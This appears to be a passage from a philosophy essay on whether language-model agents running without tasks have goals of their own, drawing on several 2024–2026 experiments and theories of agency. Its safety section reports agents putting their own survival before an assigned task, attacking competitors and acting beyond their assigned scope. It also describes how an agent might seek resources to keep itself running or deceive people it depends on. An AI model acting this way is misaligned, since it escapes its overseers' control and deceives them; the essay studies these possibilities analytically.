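| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
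| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

One o3 agent started with ant colonies, which find short routes by laying scent trails, and proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes. Over the following cycles it turned this idea into an algorithm, worked out when the algorithm would be stable, and wrote a program to test it. Since it couldn't run the program, it went through the code step by step and found four bugs. This is goal-directed behaviour, because the agent pursued one aim over many steps and corrected its mistakes.

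A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It wrote that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but then started by rereading its stored description of itself.

Three of the six models followed the same pattern in all their runs. If each run had picked a pattern at random, in the proportions Szeider found overall, three or more models would be this consistent only about 3 per cent of the time. But Szeider also set the models to vary their wording very little, so runs from the same prompt should be similar anyway. The difference between models is more informative, because GPT-5 always built things and Opus always philosophised, although both had the same instructions and tools. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the agents' behaviour.

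### An operator and a prompt

The agents were not socially isolated. They sent the operator about 79 messages, and some of the replies changed what they did. The Gemini agent asked what its purpose was, and the operator told it to explore whatever interested it. An Opus agent gave up a comparison with Gödel's theorems when the operator questioned it. Later, after the operator remarked that their exchange couldn't be an infinite game "since I'm mortal", the agent wrote that limited time gives things meaning. That looks a good deal like participatory sense-making. However, the o3 agents averaged less than one message per run and still completed long projects, so conversation with the operator can't explain everything the agents did.

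The prompt also influenced the agent by describing it as "designed for continuous exploration" and telling it to choose what to explore. An agent that then explores is at least partly following an instruction.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) left out the operator and found much less activity. They gave ten models, most of them smaller or older than Szeider's, folders of records from invented public services, such as a hospital planning its wards. The records contained fixable problems, such as reviews still awaiting a decision. In 1,800 runs the prompt set no task, and one version was "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of these runs, but in 80.3 per cent they wrote no file and carried on until they reached the limit on turns or time. When the prompt asked for a summary, 86 per cent of runs produced something.

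This was a related study, not a replication. It used files to decide which runs were idle, so an agent that spent fifty turns reasoning about its own nature would count as idle if it wrote none of this to a file. The agents also had nobody to ask for instructions, and in 32.4 per cent of the open-ended runs an agent said that it needed one. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model in both studies, produced a file or a task of its own in about a third of its open-ended runs, whereas all three of Szeider's Sonnet agents had kept busy.

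An idle agent keeps running because the loop runs the model again until it outputs the action that ends the run, whereas a bored office worker who keeps rereading the same memo stays for some reason, such as her salary. Fifty turns of rereading by the agent may therefore show only that nothing led the model to output that action.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) looked more directly for curiosity, although its agents had tasks. One agent listed a command called "solution" among those available and moved on without finding out what it did. When researchers put the solution to a task in the prompt, agents solved 76 per cent of the tasks, so they could use such information. The paper concludes that they lacked a spontaneous tendency to investigate. They may instead have been sticking to their instructions, as an honest student might leave an answer key closed.

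### Six agents with a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks and gave them lasting memories, internet access and contact with people and one another. Each agent had a budget, and the researchers treated running out of money as death. The agents produced essays, a small game and more than a thousand pieces of music, although nobody had assigned these.

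At first the agents mostly reacted to messages. Their default instructions described them as personal assistants with no independent goals. In late April the researchers replaced this with a description of the agents as artificial life. The share of the agents' messages that didn't follow a recent message from anyone else then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues admit that they can't separate spontaneous change from the effect of the new description. The agents' behaviour under the old instructions doesn't show what they would do by themselves either, since those instructions also gave them a role.

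Over the weeks, the agents became easier to tell apart by their self-directed writing, but they continued to sound alike in conversation. The measure tracked what the agents wrote about, and they had different memories and in some cases different underlying models, so this result may not show that an agent becomes an individual on its own rather than in company. The agents also weren't alone between conversations in any strong sense, since their memories were full of other agents and people.

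### The enactive case against

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judge language models by the conditions for agency that Barandiaran proposed earlier with Di Paolo and Rohde. They conclude that a model has no individuality, because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. It isn't clear what the individual would be, since the hardware works the same way whatever text it processes. A model also has no norms of its own, because engineers define the error that training reduces, and nothing happens to the model if it fails.

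The remaining condition is that an agent must be a source of its interactions. Barandiaran and Almendros think a model only partly fails this. A prompt drives its response, but the model adds to the text it is responding to and so can influence what it does next. Szeider's loop gave the models many opportunities to do this. A separate program started each cycle, but that program could count as part of the agent, just as a person's body is part of her even though it wakes her without her deciding to wake.

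Barandiaran and Almendros add that models don't notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. This is a poor reason to deny them norms. The o3 agent found its bugs without anyone pointing them out, and even a system that caught every mistake might be applying someone else's standard.

They also compare a language model with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. The comparison suits Szeider's agents, but Leonard's notes work because he still wants revenge each time he reads them. Training gives a model tendencies that its notes don't contain, as the contrast between GPT-5 and Opus shows, and these might play the part of Leonard's desire. They are internal to the model, but as Oudeyer and Kaplan warned, an internal motive needn't be intrinsic.

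Other critics base their arguments on understanding and life. Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson argued in 2024 that language models are models rather than agents, and that being able to predict is not the same as understanding causes. Their argument is more convincing for a model that only continues text than for an agent that tries something and finds out what happens. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argued the same year that language is an activity in which people take part with their bodies and have something at stake. Johannes Jaeger holds that organisms can set their own goals because they make themselves, while an algorithm gets its goals from outside. Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Jaeger's argument is more relevant here, because one could accept Seth's view and still think that an unconscious program has goals.

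The OpenLife budget was meant to give agents something at stake. None earned enough to keep running, so the researchers started paying them a basic income of $15 a day. One agent later sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a nurse may do what is good for a patient while the patient does nothing, and the allowance kept the agents going in a similar way. The researchers could also have dropped their rule about death without changing the agents.

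Barandiaran and Almendros count a person's identity, understood as a network of habits, among the sources of norms. The OpenLife agents had something comparable, because they could rewrite files describing who they were, and the system loaded these files each time an agent woke. But unlike a habit, a file stays on a disk even if nobody uses it. The agents' memory was closer to a habit, since the system kept adjusting and pruning it. The enactive objection is therefore strong against the language models in these experiments, but it depends on how an agent is organised and doesn't rule out every agent that contains a language model.

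### Accounts that require only pursuit

Other philosophers don't require an agent to make itself. Patrick Butlin argued in 2024 that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thought that those that use a model of their surroundings to compare possible actions can, in a sense, act for reasons. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), Leonard Dung breaks agency down into goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. This breakdown suits the o3 agent, which planned a good deal but could affect almost nothing outside its own notes.

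*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) contrasts two views of agency. On the mechanistic view, taken from Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent represents how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and acts when the two don't match. Dai thinks a language model could qualify, since its prompt and later training could specify how things should be. On the volitional view, an agent makes decisions according to its own desires, and Dai denies that an AI system can be an ethical agent in this sense. A goal supplied by a user is enough for agency on the mechanistic view, so someone who holds that view can agree with the enactivist that the goal is derived.

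The view that goals depend on an agent's surroundings doesn't rule out artificial agents. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes an agent as a system whose history, abilities and environment always influence its goals, and whose actions change those factors in turn. The paper suggests that a language-model agent with a memory and suitable tools could meet this standard.

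Ward requires an agent to adapt its behaviour to coherent goals in a wide range of environments, and notes that irrelevant details of a prompt can change what a language model does. Ten cycles under a single prompt are therefore weak evidence of a lasting goal. Kozachek and Srivastava partly test this by comparing their folders of records with a nearly empty one. The models that produced the most in one setting tended to produce the most in the other (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order). Some tendencies evidently survive a change of surroundings, though a tendency to produce files is much less than a goal.

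It isn't obvious whose goal the ant algorithm was. Nobody assigned it, so it wasn't a derived goal in the simple sense. But o3 had been prompted to explore, and training had probably left it inclined towards projects. The goal may have been new even though the tendency behind it was not, like the pattern on Millikan's chameleon. An origin in training doesn't by itself show that the goal wasn't the agent's own, any more than the origin of a person's motives shows that they aren't the person's own.

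Training can produce a goal nobody intended. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had learned to pursue something other than the coin its trainers rewarded it for collecting, but this hardly shows that reaching the end mattered to it.

### Is a model trained on human text ever solitary?

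A model that runs without messages from anyone is at most as socially isolated as the castaway. Barandiaran and Almendros write that "No LLM is an island", because its abilities depend on an enormous amount of human writing and on the people who select the data and correct the answers. But unlike the castaway's uncle, most of the writers never dealt with the learner. In this respect the model is like a child who has only ever listened to her neighbours through a wall, and so has learned from other people without having their company.

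In its initial training, a model is in much the same position. It predicts the next word of a conversation, but the people in the conversation don't respond to the prediction. By De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition, this isn't social interaction, since the two sides don't regulate their influence on each other. In later training, people often rate the model's answers, which is closer to social interaction. Once the model is in use, people respond to it, but a conversation doesn't change the model itself unless engineers later train it on the transcript.

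So the model has a social history, though mostly one made up of other people's interactions. Barandiaran and Almendros go further and regard human writing as part of what a language model is, a kind of body. But if a random process produced an exact copy of a trained model, the copy would generate the same answers without any such history. As with Swampman, whether this matters depends on whether meaning or purpose requires a history. Human writing is clearly a cause of the model's abilities, but calling it part of those abilities requires an argument like Millikan's or Davidson's.

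These agents are therefore poor evidence about a mind that has never interacted with others. When one of them writes about what it is, it uses words that people developed by talking to one another about things they could all see. Even in its private notes, it may be continuing a human conversation, much as socialised people stay social when alone. An agent trained from scratch in an empty simulated world would be a better test, though it would have no language in which to report a goal.

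### Why safety doesn't depend on whose goals they are

A homing torpedo is dangerous even though the navy chose its target. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises this point, holding that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at finding means to ends, so a very intelligent agent could pursue a foolish or harmful goal that somebody had given it.

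Bostrom and Steve Omohundro also argued that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same means useful. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep a website online for a year. The agent must itself stay running, and it needs access to the server and money to pay for it. If it plans far enough ahead, it may try to secure all of these even though the user mentioned none of them. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of another goal.

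Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains why the original goal needn't be the agent's own. Aristotle thought that an oak has ends by nature, whereas a bed has only the ends that people give it. He also held that an end makes certain means necessary, as a saw has to be hard if it is to cut wood, even though the saw doesn't want to cut anything. The same is true of an end that people impose on an AI system. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals as a feature of such systems and not expect to eliminate them. This is plausible for long tasks in open environments, but a developer can also shorten the task or add a stopping condition.

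Experiments with agents left alone offer only limited evidence about whether they have goals of their own. None of Szeider's agents asked for more abilities or tried to continue past the end of its session, but they had little opportunity to do so in ten cycles with a memory and an operator. In an earlier simulation that Masumori and colleagues cite, some language-model agents put their survival before their assigned task when resources were scarce, and some attacked competitors. In 2026 developers disclosed that some agents had acted beyond their assigned scope, but Fourie notes that no one has attributed these acts to a particular person, company or system, so it is unclear whose goals they served.

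The source of a goal matters to someone who wants to change it. If the goal comes from a prompt, a new prompt may be enough, but a tendency from training may require more training. If an agent's goals came from its need to maintain itself, as the enactive account requires, removing them might mean taking the agent apart. Masumori and colleagues are more hopeful about such agents, because an agent that depends on people for its survival could have a reason to get along with them. But it could also have a reason to deceive them.

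### Do interests require goals of one's own?

A being has interests if things can go well or badly for it, and many philosophers think we should take such interests into account for the being's own sake. Even if only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, it doesn't follow that a language-model agent can't have interests. A newborn baby in pain has an interest in the pain stopping, whether or not she has any plans. A collie can suffer if its owner keeps it in a flat, even though breeders gave it its eagerness to herd. Both have interests because they mind what happens to them, wherever their wants came from.

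Having goals of its own may not be enough to give a system moral status. On the enactive account bacteria have such goals, but few people think that killing bacteria wrongs them. Some environmental ethicists hold that every living thing has a good that deserves respect. Anyone who disagrees needs a criterion beyond self-maintenance, and the usual one is the capacity to feel. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a sufficiently robust kind of agency might also be enough. If so, a system that never felt anything could have interests, and it would matter more whether the goals have to be its own.

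Owning one's goals matters more clearly to whether a being has a will that others could override. Ward, drawing partly on Frankfurt, treats the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them as one of the conditions for being a person. He knew of no tests for this kind of reflection in AI systems, but he warns that if they were persons, trying to control them and align them with human values might be "ethically untenable". The OpenLife agents rewrote the files that guided their later behaviour. This is a little like taking a motive as one's own, but an agent could make the same edit because its instructions described it as an agent that makes such edits.

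Asking the agents is unlikely to settle whether they mind anything. Szeider had each of the six models rate the records of all 18 runs on a scale from 1, for no experience, to 10, for experience as rich as a human's. GPT-5 gave its own runs an average of 1, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own an average of 8.3. The models' ratings of one Gemini agent's record ranged from 1 to 9.
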